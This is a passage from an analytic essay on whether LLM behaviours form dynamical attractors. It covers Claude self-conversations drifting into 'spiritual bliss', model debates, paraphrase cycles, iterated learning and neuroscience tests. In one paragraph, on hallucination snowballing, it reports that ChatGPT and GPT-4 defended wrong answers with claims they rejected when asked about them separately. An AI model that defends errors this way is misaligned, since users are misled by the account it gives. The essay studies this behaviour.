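Chance could also produce the best-layer figures. With 24 trials and a true rate of 68 percent, the standard deviation is about 9.5 percentage points, and the highest of 28 such results would typically be about 87 percent. The same calculation for correction gives about 31 percent. In another test, Akarlar repeated the patch at the layer that had given 87.5 percent and got 58.3 percent. He describes the best-layer results as exploratory and calls for at least 100 trials per condition.

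He also found that the correction rate rose from 12.5 to 33.3 percent when he patched four steps in a row instead of one, and took this as a sign of a deep basin. But the same one-step patch gave 20.8 and 29.2 percent in his other tests, so much of the rise may be noise. Patching more steps also supplies more information from the correct run, which would help even if there were no basin.

There are more general reasons not to infer a basin from a difference between the two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that putting a bad activation into a good run shows what the behaviour needs, while putting a good activation into a bad run shows what is enough to restore it. The two results needn't match. In tasks that involved translation and changing verbs to the past tense, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation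 Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that transplanting the right activation at one layer had less than 2 percent of the effect of doing so at that layer and every later one. A failed correction may therefore mean only that the information was spread across several layers.

One preliminary result in Akarlar's study looks more like a restoring force. When he removed a direction associated with hallucination from the activations, the model rebuilt it within two or three steps. But the prompt and the partial answer were still in the context, so the model could have recomputed the same signal from them.

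Conditioning on earlier text makes some hallucinations persist. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually committed to yes or no in their first word, then defended wrong answers with claims they rejected when asked about them separately. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which compared four models, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The highest figure came from the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters. About 29 percent of its claims were unsupported after a supported claim, which implies about 50 percent after an unsupported one, so it returned to a supported claim about half the time. If we treat the claims as a two-state process, the difference of 0.21 corresponds to f, meaning that about a fifth of the displacement survives from one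 claim to the next.

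## Models talking to copies of themselves

When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task, they usually begin with polite greetings and end with blessings or silence. Anthropic described this in the model's system card (May 2025), its report on testing the model, and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The copies stop talking like assistants although nobody pushes them to, which suggests that assistant behaviour is not an attractor for this kind of conversation.

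### From greetings to silence

Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Each instance's reply became the other's next message, so nothing new came in from outside. In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the pair soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed lavish gratitude and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space in place of sentences.

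Anthropic's first figure covers only talk of consciousness, and the card describes cosmic themes as present in "most" conversations at turn 30. Later accounts sometimes apply the first figure to the whole progression. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping, reports that over 90 percent of conversations go through every phase, and the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reports that about 100 percent end in bliss.

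Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5 percent. Emoji use varied much more. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 percent of conversations, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, roughly nine-tenths of the total implied by the average of 15 per conversation. The conversations therefore share a vocabulary and a mood but do not all end in the same text.

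The model also reached the spiritual bliss state in automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 percent of these conversations reached it within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network on the darknet and ended with lines of Buddhist verse. These tests are better evidence of an attractor than the free conversations, because they started in very different places and the original task was presumably still in the context. But the other 87 percent did not reach the state in that time, so if there is a basin of attraction, either most of these starting points lie outside it or reaching the state from them takes more than 50 turns.

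*Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish about the finding, adds some informal evidence of convergence. Bowman had written prompts meant to produce a different style of AI conversation he had seen online, full of apocalyptic prophecy, but he got almost none of it and bliss kept appearing instead. He also says that when two instances finish discussing a topic, they thank each other and then drift into bliss. However, prompts that steer firmly toward something else do prevent it, and he gives no counts.

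The rule for ending a conversation also matters. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but had not reached the spiritual phase. The bliss state therefore appears only when the software keeps prompting the instances for another turn.

Newer models may show less spiritual behaviour. *Section 5*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), lists a reduction compared with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison comes from an automated audit, which may not match what two copies would do when left alone.

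### How a small bias could grow

The best-known explanation is in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He compares self-conversation to an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce its copy, and so on hundreds of times. Everyone in the picture eventually became a distorted caricature of a Black person. He suggests that the model has a slight bias toward adding diversity, which is too small to notice in one image but accumulates when each output becomes the next input. Similarly, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and the model may have settled on a character who is "kind of a hippie". Claude still stays on topic when asked about flatworm genetics, but the bias grows when two copies talk for long enough.

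The default model from the first section, with its fixed level m and its sensitivity b to the latest message, can express this. In self-play, that message is the other copy's last reply, so the formula becomes:

x(t) = m + b·x(t−1) + noise

Let a score of 0 represent a neutral assistant reply, and more negative scores represent more spiritual replies. Suppose m = −0.4 and b = 0.9. A reply to a neutral message scores −0.4, which a reader would hardly notice. The next scores −0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.76, and the one after that −1.08. The score is about −2.1 at the seventh reply and −3.8 at the thirtieth, and it levels off at m/(1 − b) = −4, ten times the original bias.

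This is the pull-back model with b in place of f. A single instance that reacts only to the latest message has only a default, but two of them in a loop have an attractor at −4, to which they would return after a push. The attractor is a property of the loop, since a person who kept sending neutral messages would keep the same model at −0.4 indefinitely. Nobody has measured m or b for Claude, so the numbers only illustrate how a long-run state can differ from the starting mode that near-empty prompts sample.

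In an article that Stuff republished as *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025), the philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah suggests that the training text, or the features the models extracted from it, probably biases them toward spiritual language. This bias could be the source of m. But by itself it would produce as much spiritual language at turn 1 as at turn 30, so explaining the change also requires a feedback loop like Alexander's.

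Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, raised a difficulty for Alexander's account. If each copy exaggerates the other, the conversation should become more and more manic, but instead it calms down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, because the conversations pass through distinct phases, from coherent philosophy to speculation, manic joy and finally near silence. The formula above can't reproduce these phases, since x moves steadily toward one level and stays there.

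The instances may fall silent because they have already said goodbye and have little left to say, while the software still requires a reply. The early stopping in Anthropic's other condition is consistent with this. Alternatively, the model may be treating the conversation as a familiar kind of story, such as one in which two machines discover each other and transcend language. The phases would then come from a default that covers the whole story, and no reply would need to exaggerate the one before it.

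The simplest form of evidence accumulation does not easily explain why the results are so uniform. It allows single runs to settle into different characters, but the average across runs should not shift predictably. Here, nearly all runs move in the same direction. Either the model already expected a spiritual ending at the first turn, as it would if it were following a familiar plot, or its replies consistently go beyond what the text so far warrants.

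A third proposal is that Claude steers toward bliss because it prefers it. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* treats this as one of three plausible explanations, along with the dynamics of conversation and the limitations of the model. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described them as joyful and concluded that such interactions should continue. But a model may call a state joyful without having steered toward it, and it might say the same of many other states. When the instances could leave, they left before reaching bliss, which is hard to explain if they were aiming for it.

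### Other models end elsewhere

Some models usually end somewhere other than bliss. Informal experiments in February 2026 had many models talk to copies of themselves for 30 turns, using the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and five open-ended opening prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and then revise them in numbered versions. Grok 4.1 Fast produced streams of invented techno-mystical words. When the opening prompt asked GPT-5.2 to discuss climbing, the conversation began with ordinary advice and ended with both copies repeating the same sentence about how gyms grade their routes.

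In one run, the system prompt told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks, write code or number its versions. The copies chatted normally at first, but by turn 22 they had built another branching decision procedure. This looks like a return to the earlier behaviour while the instruction against it was still in the context. But the same thing would happen if the instruction gradually lost influence, as might also happen with assigned personas. In three runs with the same ban and climbing as the topic, the copies kept talking about climbing to the end.

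The experiments also included OLMo 3, an open model whose developers release versions from different stages of training. The finished model had no consistent end state. Partway through instruction tuning, every run got stuck in a two-turn loop of identical messages, many of them stock offers of help. The next stage of training made the conversations more varied, but late in reinforcement learning four runs out of five ended in short meditative lines. So a long-run state can stay within the assistant register, and further training can replace it with another.

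One theory is that long self-conversations push a model so far from its training that it reverts to behaving like a base model. The repetition in early versions of OLMo fits that theory. The meditative endings fit it less well, because they became more common as training went on.

Readers of the transcripts objected that all five open-ended prompts invited the models to explore freely, which may have encouraged spiritual answers. The prompts were also close to paraphrases of one another, so they hardly tested whether conversations with different starts converge. One apparent end state, in which Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been a human all along, occurred only once and came after the model generated a stray "Human:" label, which suggests confusion about the chat format. One reader found that two ordinary copies of GPT-4o produced dull business reports, but that GPT-4o joined in mystical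 exchanges when its partner already had a mystical persona. The same model can therefore reach different endings depending on how the conversation starts.

In a separate attempt to map such states, DeepSeek-V3 was given 1,000 long conversations from a public collection and asked at the end of each to describe what it was feeling. Its answers formed five clusters, and the content of a conversation predicted the cluster moderately well. But this was an open loop, because each conversation produced only one answer, which was not fed into anything afterwards. A default that responds to its context would also give different kinds of answer after different kinds of conversation.

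### Debates that separate by model

Ko and Geiping compared models more systematically by having pairs of them debate 20 controversial topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty, for 20 turns. In self-play, one copy supported the proposition and the other opposed it. Every debate on a topic opened with the same scripted message. The system prompt placed the models in "a vibrant online discussion forum", so the debates don't directly test the assistant persona.

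The researchers converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. In the plots, the conversations start in the same area and gradually move to a different region for each model. The same pattern appeared when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds. A different embedding method gave similar results.

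Ko and Geiping measured how distinct the regions are with a separation score. For each model, the score is the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own endpoints. They take a score above 1 to mean that a region is separate from its neighbours. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

Every possible score is at least 1, however. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Therefore

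score = 1 + (neighbour's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread

Two models with identical regions would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. A low score doesn't prove overlap, because a neighbour with a very small spread also lowers it. If we remove both spreads, the squared distance between centres is larger than the model's own spread only for Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku. For Nemotron, it is less than a third of the model's own spread.

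Regions can still be distinguishable at such distances in a space of 384 dimensions, because the spread is divided among many directions. A second test, the silhouette score, also supports some separation. The score is near 0 for points with no grouping and 1 for perfect grouping. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is weak but higher than random labels produced. Grouping by topic gave a slightly negative score, but this result is not very informative because the researchers had already removed most of the differences between topics.

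### The house-style objection

Suppose every model has no attractor, only a fixed style that it keeps from the first reply to the last. One model might praise its partner, for example, and another might write in slogans. In the default model, each would have its own m, and their endpoints would occupy different regions, as Ko and Geiping found. New random seeds or neutral roles would not change the regions, because the style belongs to the model. These controls show that the regions are reproducible, which they would be with either a default or an attractor.

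The plots also don't show convergence from different starts. The openings differed mainly in topic, and subtracting each topic's average removes much of that difference, leaving a common start from which the models diverge. That common start seems to be the scripted message rather than anything the models wrote. Six of the eight models have the same spread at turn 1 to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely if each had written its own text. The models' first real replies could already have differed in style.

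The changes during the debates are a better answer to the objection, because a fixed style would have produced similar figures at the start and the end. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, classified each reply by its function. For Claude Haiku, the share of commentary on the conversation itself rose from 6.5 percent in the first three turns to 47.6 percent in the last three. For GPT-4o mini, social filler with no argument in it rose from 1.5 to 50.6 percent. For Grok 4.1, elaboration on earlier claims rose from 17.7 to 43.8 percent.

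All the models changed in some of the same ways. Average agreement, for instance, rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, so any long debate between models may drift toward politeness. But the models also became less alike, because commentary and filler were rare in every model's early turns and common only in some models' later ones. This rules out the simplest default, but not a default inside a feedback loop, where each model has its own small bias and its own sensitivity to the latest message. Such a loop has an attractor, as the calculation for Claude showed, and its location would differ between models with different values of m and b.

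It is less clear whether the debates had reached an attractor by turn 20. If different topics led to the same state, the spread between topics should shrink. It did for only three of the eight models. It grew by about half for Claude Haiku, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron, and more than doubled for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for only ten turns. Embeddings mix style and subject matter, so perhaps the style converges while the subject matter doesn't. The conversations were also still moving away from their original topics at the last reply, which the study treats as the endpoint, so they may not have settled by then.

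### Mixed pairs and a push that never stops

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6 percent closer together, across 17 pairs, than when each model debated itself. Models also picked up habits from their partners. In a debate about phones in schools, Claude Haiku repeatedly questioned whether the two sides had reached real agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite began to analyse the conversation in the same way.

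Pull measures how far a model moved along the line from its self-play endpoint to its partner's. A pull of 0 means that the model stayed at its own endpoint, and 1 means that it reached its partner's. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665, but the comparison is uneven because Claude Haiku faced five partners and GPT-4.1 nano faced only GPT-4o mini. In that pair, GPT-4o mini moved about 0.30 of the way toward GPT-4.1 nano's endpoint, so the two finished at almost the same point along the line.

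Chance can also create some apparent pull. The self-play endpoint is both the start of the movement and one end of the line, and the same kind of coupling affected the slope test for bounded drift. If a model's self-play endpoint happens to lie far from the model's own average, a second run will tend to land closer to that average through regression to the mean. In a space with many dimensions, part of that movement counts as movement toward the partner.

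The published spreads give a rough upper limit for this effect. If all the variation between a model's endpoints were chance, it could produce an apparent pull of up to about 0.43 for Claude Haiku and 0.55 for GPT-4.1 nano. The real figures are probably lower, because some of the variation comes from the topics, which are matched in this comparison. GPT-4.1 nano's pull of 0.665 is above its limit, while Claude Haiku's 0.266 is not, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 nano moved is much firmer. This problem doesn't affect the reduced distance between partners.

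Even an accurate measure of pull would not show whether there is a restoring force, because the partner writes every other message and so pushes throughout the debate. A model that finishes 0.27 of the way toward its partner could be a default that isn't very sensitive to the latest message. It could also be a pull-back model with f = 0.6 that receives a push of 0.108 at each turn. Under a steady push, that model's shift settles at 2.5 times the push, and 2.5 × 0.108 = 0.27.

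The default and the pull-back model predict different behaviour only after the partner stops. Under the default, the language model would return to its own style in its next reply to a neutral message, whereas under the pull-back model its displacement would shrink gradually, to 0.16, then 0.10, then 0.06. No partner stops in these debates, so to see a return, an experimenter would have to remove the partner halfway through, leave its messages in the transcript, and let the language model continue with a copy of itself.

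## Repeated paraphrasing and retelling

If a language model paraphrases a sentence and then keeps paraphrasing its own output, it soon begins to alternate between two versions. This loop is simpler than a conversation between two copies of a model, because each output replaces the last and no transcript builds up. The alternation can only appear when paraphrasing is repeated, but the model's ordinary preferences about wording may be enough to produce it.

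### Two versions in turn

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences. The models were Mistral-7B, two sizes of Llama 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The Qwen models and GPT-4o-mini also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences. Each chain of paraphrases ran for 15 rounds at temperature 0.6. In every round the model wrote ten candidates, and only the most probable one became the input for the next round.

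In one GPT-4o-mini chain, the seventh and ninth versions began "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard". The eighth began "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection". To measure this pattern, the researchers used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score is

τ = 1 − average distance between each version and the version two rounds earlier

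A τ of 1 means that every version exactly repeats the one two rounds before. In English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so τ alone doesn't prove alternation. But when every version was compared with every other, the odd-numbered and even-numbered versions formed separate clusters.

The later steps also became more predictable in both directions. At first, the model would have had difficulty reconstructing a text from its paraphrase. By the end, it could predict the earlier text from the paraphrase almost as well as it could predict the paraphrase from the earlier text.

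The cycle persisted through several changes to the loop. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature as far as 1.5 made the versions differ more, but they still alternated, and higher settings produced nonsense. If the researchers still passed on the most probable candidate, doing so would have removed much of the added randomness. The cycle also persisted when they picked one of four instructions at random each round, or switched among four models. Models from different developers therefore seem to share many wording preferences. A more demanding instruction to vary vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.

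Wang and colleagues also edited the text directly, changing 5 percent of it after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. They conclude that small changes of vocabulary don't push a text out of the basin. The drop for synonyms is small, but the edits themselves could account for all of it if the compared texts included them.

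These edits continued throughout the chain, and τ only measures whether a chain keeps repeating itself. A chain that moved to a new pair of versions and stayed there would soon score as highly as one that returned to its old pair. To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter would have to edit the text once and check which pair the chain settled into.

The experiment also doesn't show that different starting texts converge. Each sentence has its own pair of versions, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A basin here would be a set of texts with roughly the same meaning, and one could look for it by starting from many wordings of one sentence.

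A simple explanation for the alternation is that the model has two wordings of a sentence that it is most likely to produce, A and B. The instruction to paraphrase rules out repeating the input, so the model writes B when given A and A when given B. Wang and colleagues tested a variation in which the model also saw the version before the input and had to write something different from both. The cycle lengthened from two steps to three, as expected if the model keeps producing the most likely wording still allowed.

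Scores were also high for other tasks, including 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese. But in translation the instruction alternates between the two directions, so any chain that settled down would repeat every second round.

### The telephone game

Psychologists have studied chains of retelling since the 1930s, when Frederic Bartlett had people pass material from one to the next. Perez, Kovač and colleagues replaced the people with language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They gave six models 20 human-written texts and asked them to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each output became the only text in the next prompt. The chains ran for 50 steps, with five runs per text, and the researchers scored every output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

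To find attractors, they fitted a line that predicts a chain's final score from its initial one:

final = I + s · initial

For a line with intercept I and slope s, the attractor's position is I/(1 − s), the score that the line maps to itself. Its strength is 1 − s, so a strength of 1 means that the final score doesn't depend on the initial one. By this definition, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, at a score near zero. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it.

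A plain default would also score a perfect 1, because if a model ignored its input and wrote whatever it usually writes, the final score would be unrelated to the initial one. Even a weak pull-back gives a strength close to 1 after 50 steps. With f = 0.9, only about half a percent of the initial displacement is left by then. The ranking of the tasks may therefore reflect how much of the input each one requires the model to keep. A continuation doesn't have to repeat any of the text it continues, and the next model in the chain never sees the original.

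The changes between the first step and later ones are better evidence that the loop matters. A model that ignored its input would reach its final distribution of scores at the first step. In most conditions, the distribution kept moving away from where it was after one step. Reading difficulty, for example, changed little in one retelling but greatly over many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama-3-8B after one step, but Llama was much less toxic after nine.

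Perez and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of two models. Post-training shifted the end states toward shorter and more difficult texts, but did not clearly change their toxicity or positivity. So the low-toxicity end state doesn't seem to depend on training the model as an assistant.

### A chain of learners with nothing but a prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved that a prior alone can make a chain converge. In the model, every learner starts with the same prior, which gives a probability to each possible language. The learner hears some sentences from the previous learner and uses them to update these probabilities, which gives a posterior. It then picks a language at random according to the posterior and produces sentences in that language for the next learner.

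The theorem is that the probability of a learner speaking a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. It holds under the same conditions as the Markov-chain theorem about language models. To see why the prior is the end point, suppose the speakers' languages are already distributed like the prior. Their sentences are then distributed as the next learners expected. Data that match expectations leave the average belief unchanged, so the next learners' languages are also distributed like the prior.

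Suppose there are two languages, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each learner hears one word. Speakers of A say "a" 80 percent of the time and "b" otherwise, and speakers of B do the reverse. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | heard "a") = 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.973

P(A | heard "b") = 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.692

The chance that the next learner speaks A is then

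after a speaker of A: 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.692 ≈ 0.917

after a speaker of B: 0.2 × 0.973 + 0.8 × 0.692 ≈ 0.748

In the long run, the share of A is the chance of switching from B to A divided by the sum of both switching chances, or 0.748 / (0.748 + 0.083) = 0.9. If many chains all begin with a speaker of B, the share of A starts at 0 and rises to 0.748, 0.874 and 0.896 over the next three learners. At every step, the distance from 0.9 shrinks to about 17 percent of what it was (0.917 − 0.748 ≈ 0.17).

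This is the pull-back model with f = 0.17, applied to a probability. The chain has an attracting distribution that reflects only a prior. But a single chain never settles, because about one in twelve speakers of A is followed by a speaker of B.

More reliable data make the chain converge more slowly but don't change the long-run share of A. If the word is 99 percent reliable, about 90 percent of any gap between the current share and the long-run share remains after each step, and the long-run share is still 0.9.

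Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners instead always pick the most probable language, the end point depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior. In the example, where A has a prior of 0.9, 80 percent reliability makes A the better guess whichever word the learner hears, so every learner after the first speaks A. At 99 percent, the learner picks B after hearing "b". Each language then passes to the next learner 99 percent of the time, so in the long run the chain spends half its time in each.

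Language models can behave like either kind of learner, depending on the temperature. A chain of low-temperature outputs may therefore end up far from the distribution the model would produce in a single step.

### Models trained on their own output

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied iterated learning to model collapse, the loss of variety and quality when developers train models on text that earlier models generated. Using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, they had the current model in each generation write 50,000 passages and trained the next model on them. They always started training from the original base model, so each generation began with the same prior and only the text passed from one generation to the next. They ran ten generations, with five random seeds for each condition.

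Guo and colleagues mainly measured compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar grammatical forms. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They argue that ordinary model collapse would cause only a decline. In their account, repeated learning first makes language more regular, then degrades it because nothing rewards communication.

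To check whether the early rise came from cleaning up messy data, they started other chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. When they kept only 70 percent of the passages in each generation, compositionality held up if another model chose the passages that did best on tests of question answering, consistency and summarising, but fell if the passages were chosen at random.

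The rise and fall don't necessarily require two competing pressures. A chain of Bayesian learners with several languages can have one component that fades quickly and another that fades slowly. If the score after n generations is its long-run value plus 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, it rises until the third generation and then falls, even though each component only fades. The effect of the quality filter is stronger evidence for their account, because it shows that selection, which the theorem doesn't include, can change the chain's course.

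The two kinds of starting text also led to similar values by the tenth generation, which hints at convergence. But each pass through this loop includes training, which produces a model with a new default, so the loop can't show whether a conversation with any one of those models would return to assistant behaviour.

### What the loop adds

A prior describes what happens in one step, while an attractor describes what happens when each step's output feeds into the next. The two explanations can be compatible, because a prior combined with feedback can produce an attractor, depending on the update rule.

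If the first learner in the two-language example hears "b", the probability of A drops from 0.9 to 0.692. When each later learner hears only the previous learner's word, the average probability climbs back to 0.865 and then 0.894. A single ideal Bayesian predictor that keeps all the words in its context and adds new ones by sampling from its own predictions follows the evidence-accumulation model instead, so its average probability of A stays at 0.692 however long the runs continue. Both cases start with the same prior and first word, but only the chain of learners is pulled back towards 0.9.

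An ordinary chat keeps the transcript, so it is closer to the second loop, and convergence in a retelling chain is weak evidence about how chats behave. In a retelling chain, the original text is gone after one step, so even a complete return to the default could be washout.

To learn more than a model's default, researchers have to ask what the loop adds to a single step. When learners sample, the loop adds a gradual return but doesn't change where the chain ends up. When learners pick the best guess, it can turn a 90 percent preference into 100 percent or erase it. In self-play, feedback could turn a slight spiritual bias into a large one. Repeated paraphrasing adds an alternation that doesn't occur within a single step.

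### Why sampling learners can't alternate

The factor of 0.17 in the two-language example is the chain's second eigenvalue, the number that multiplies a displacement at each step. Griffiths and Kalish calculate it as 1 minus the sum of the two switching chances. If both chances were 1, the eigenvalue would be −1 and each learner would speak the opposite language from the previous learner, much like the alternation in the paraphrase cycle.

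A chain of learners who sample from their posteriors can't have a negative eigenvalue, however many languages there are. This follows from the definitions in Griffiths and Kalish's model. Once the chain has settled, the languages of two successive learners are independent draws from the same posterior, given the data that pass between them. For any numerical score assigned to the languages, the covariance of the two learners' scores is therefore the variance of the posterior average score, which can't be negative.

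The same reasoning applies to scores given to the texts the learners produce. It also means that texts two rounds apart can't be more strongly correlated than texts one round apart. Wang and colleagues found that texts two rounds apart were more alike than texts one round apart, which counts against the simple posterior-sampling account.

This conclusion is limited because their loop breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. They fed the most probable of ten candidates into the next step, and choosing a candidate at random reduced the periodicity. More importantly, a model that has to paraphrase a text must avoid its wording, whereas in the theorem a learner's new sentences depend on the old ones only through the language it inferred and don't have to differ from them.

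In the two-language example, picking the best guess makes the eigenvalue 0 or 0.98, so that alone doesn't cause alternation. The instruction to differ is the more likely cause, though a prior over wordings could still determine which two versions appear.

### Continuous feedback

Text makes it hard to locate a basin, because the smallest possible push is a change of one token and random sampling blurs the result. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided both problems by feeding back an embedding instead of text. Each token in a model's vocabulary has its own embedding, and Jones fed in the average of them all, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each token:

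F(x) = sum over all tokens of p(token, given x) × embedding of the token

The model's input was a fixed prompt followed by this single average, and each new average replaced the last. Because nothing was sampled at random and the transcript did not grow, the state x completely determined the next state.

Jones tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but studied Qwen2.5-0.5B in most detail. The prompt told the model that it was talking with another AI and had complete freedom. He varied the temperature and steered the activations along a direction derived from philosophical sentences. Depending on these two settings, the loop either settled into a repeating cycle or behaved chaotically, with tiny differences between starting states growing at each step.

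Several attractors can exist at the same settings. Jones proved that one case has two attracting cycles. The most probable tokens repeat "is it" in the first cycle and a blank line followed by "The existence" in the second. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which keeps strict limits on rounding error throughout a calculation. It also guarantees that nearby states return to each cycle, but only within about 10^−205 of the first and 10^−211 of the second. The real basins may be far larger, and in ordinary numerical runs the loop reached the first cycle from Jones's standard starting state.

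He could also calculate restoring forces directly from the network instead of estimating them by regression. In a third cycle, which has eight steps, a small displacement shrinks to about 1 percent of its size with each full pass around the loop. This fraction is a strict counterpart of f.

Jones located a basin boundary at settings where two attracting six-step cycles coexist. He adjusted the temperature until tiny changes up or down sent the same starting state to different cycles. Near that temperature, the loop first stayed close to a third six-step cycle, which attracts in most directions but repels in one. Each time he cut the distance to that temperature by a factor of about 2.7, the loop stayed there for roughly 25.8 more steps, close to the 25.7 predicted from that cycle's properties. The boundary also disappeared from his map when he used a different starting state, as a basin boundary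 can. He describes this as strong numerical evidence rather than proof.

These results show that a trained language model's next-token probabilities can support attractors and boundaries in the strict sense, but also that whether a cycle exists can depend on the update rule. The "is it" cycle exists because the average mixes competing continuations. Jones found no steering strength in the range he tested at which it would be a cycle if the loop fed back only the most probable token.

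The results provide little evidence about whether the assistant is an attractor in ordinary chat, which Jones treats as a different system. Sampling would replace each average with a single token, so any basin would be at most metastable. A chat also keeps its transcript, while his loop carries only one vector from step to step. None of his cycles amounts to a persona, and random steering directions produced chaos at least as readily as the philosophical direction did.

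He also tested whether chaos in a model's feedback loop was related to the accuracy of its ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate with prompts that made the loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once he accounted for the problems' difficulty.

Along one range of temperatures, he found 182 settings where the loop was chaotic. In 65 of them, the most probable token followed an exactly repeating sequence for 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities never repeated. Someone who tracks a conversation through a persona score could likewise see the score settle while the underlying state keeps changing.

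## How neuroscience and ecology test for attractors

Unlike Jones with his embedding loop, neuroscientists and ecologists can rarely calculate a restoring force from a system's equations, so they usually have to disturb the system and watch what happens. In both fields, a state that appears to sustain itself may depend on something outside the system, just as a chat model's persona can depend on the user's messages. For example, a brain area might only be copying a signal from another area.

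### Criteria for attractors in the brain

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, list several signs of an attractor. Activity should stay in or near a small subset of the possible patterns and return there quickly after a disturbance. This subset should also stay the same over time, across conditions, and after the removal of tuned input, which is input that favours some candidate states over others. Matching wiring between the cells is supporting evidence, but they consider it neither necessary nor sufficient.

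They treat persistence without tuned input as the decisive sign, because a circuit with no attractor can show the first two signs. If an animal's surroundings and behaviour vary little, a circuit that copies its input will produce only a few patterns. A circuit that only passes signals forward can also erase a disturbance quickly, because new input overwrites the disturbance. The default model behaves the same way, since x returns to m as soon as the push stops.

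Two kinds of cell that represent an animal's location show why this sign matters. Place cells typically fire at particular spots in a room, and grid cells fire at many regularly spaced points. In a familiar room, both produce a small set of patterns. Place cells can keep theirs in the dark and for a short time after the animal falls asleep. During long periods of sleep, however, grid cells that fired together while the animal explored still do, while place cells lose these relationships. Khona and Fiete conclude that the grid-cell patterns are internally generated. They think place cells may get their patterns by combining input from other cells, but they leave the question open.

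Experimenters can also weaken the suspected feedback. In the circuit that holds the eyes steady, neurons keep firing at a level that matches the eye's position, even in the dark. Briefly injecting current into a single neuron doesn't make it fire persistently, and drugs that block connections between neurons make the circuit's signal decay. The persistence therefore comes from the network rather than individual cells.

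By this standard, a chat template is tuned input, because the marker that opens the assistant's turn makes the assistant more likely than other characters. A request for a recipe is also tuned input, so a persona that lasts through a hundred ordinary requests has not passed the decisive test.

### A mouse's choice between left and right

Khona and Fiete's clearest localised example of two separate attractors comes from experiments by Inagaki and colleagues (2019) on the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal area of the mouse brain. A mouse received a cue, waited about a second, and then licked left or right. During the wait, ALM activity moved toward one of two end points, one for each movement.

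There are several ways the area could hold the choice. It might have a continuous line of equally stable states, so that activity stays wherever a disturbance leaves it. It might have an attractor at each end, with a boundary between them. Or it might copy a choice that another area holds. Suppose the end points are at −1 and +1, the boundary is at 0, and activity is at +1 before the push:

| Hypothesis | After a push to +0.3 | After a push to −0.2 |
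|---|---|---|
| Line of equally stable states | Stays at +0.3 | Stays at −0.2 |
| Two attractors | Returns to +1 | Moves to −1 |
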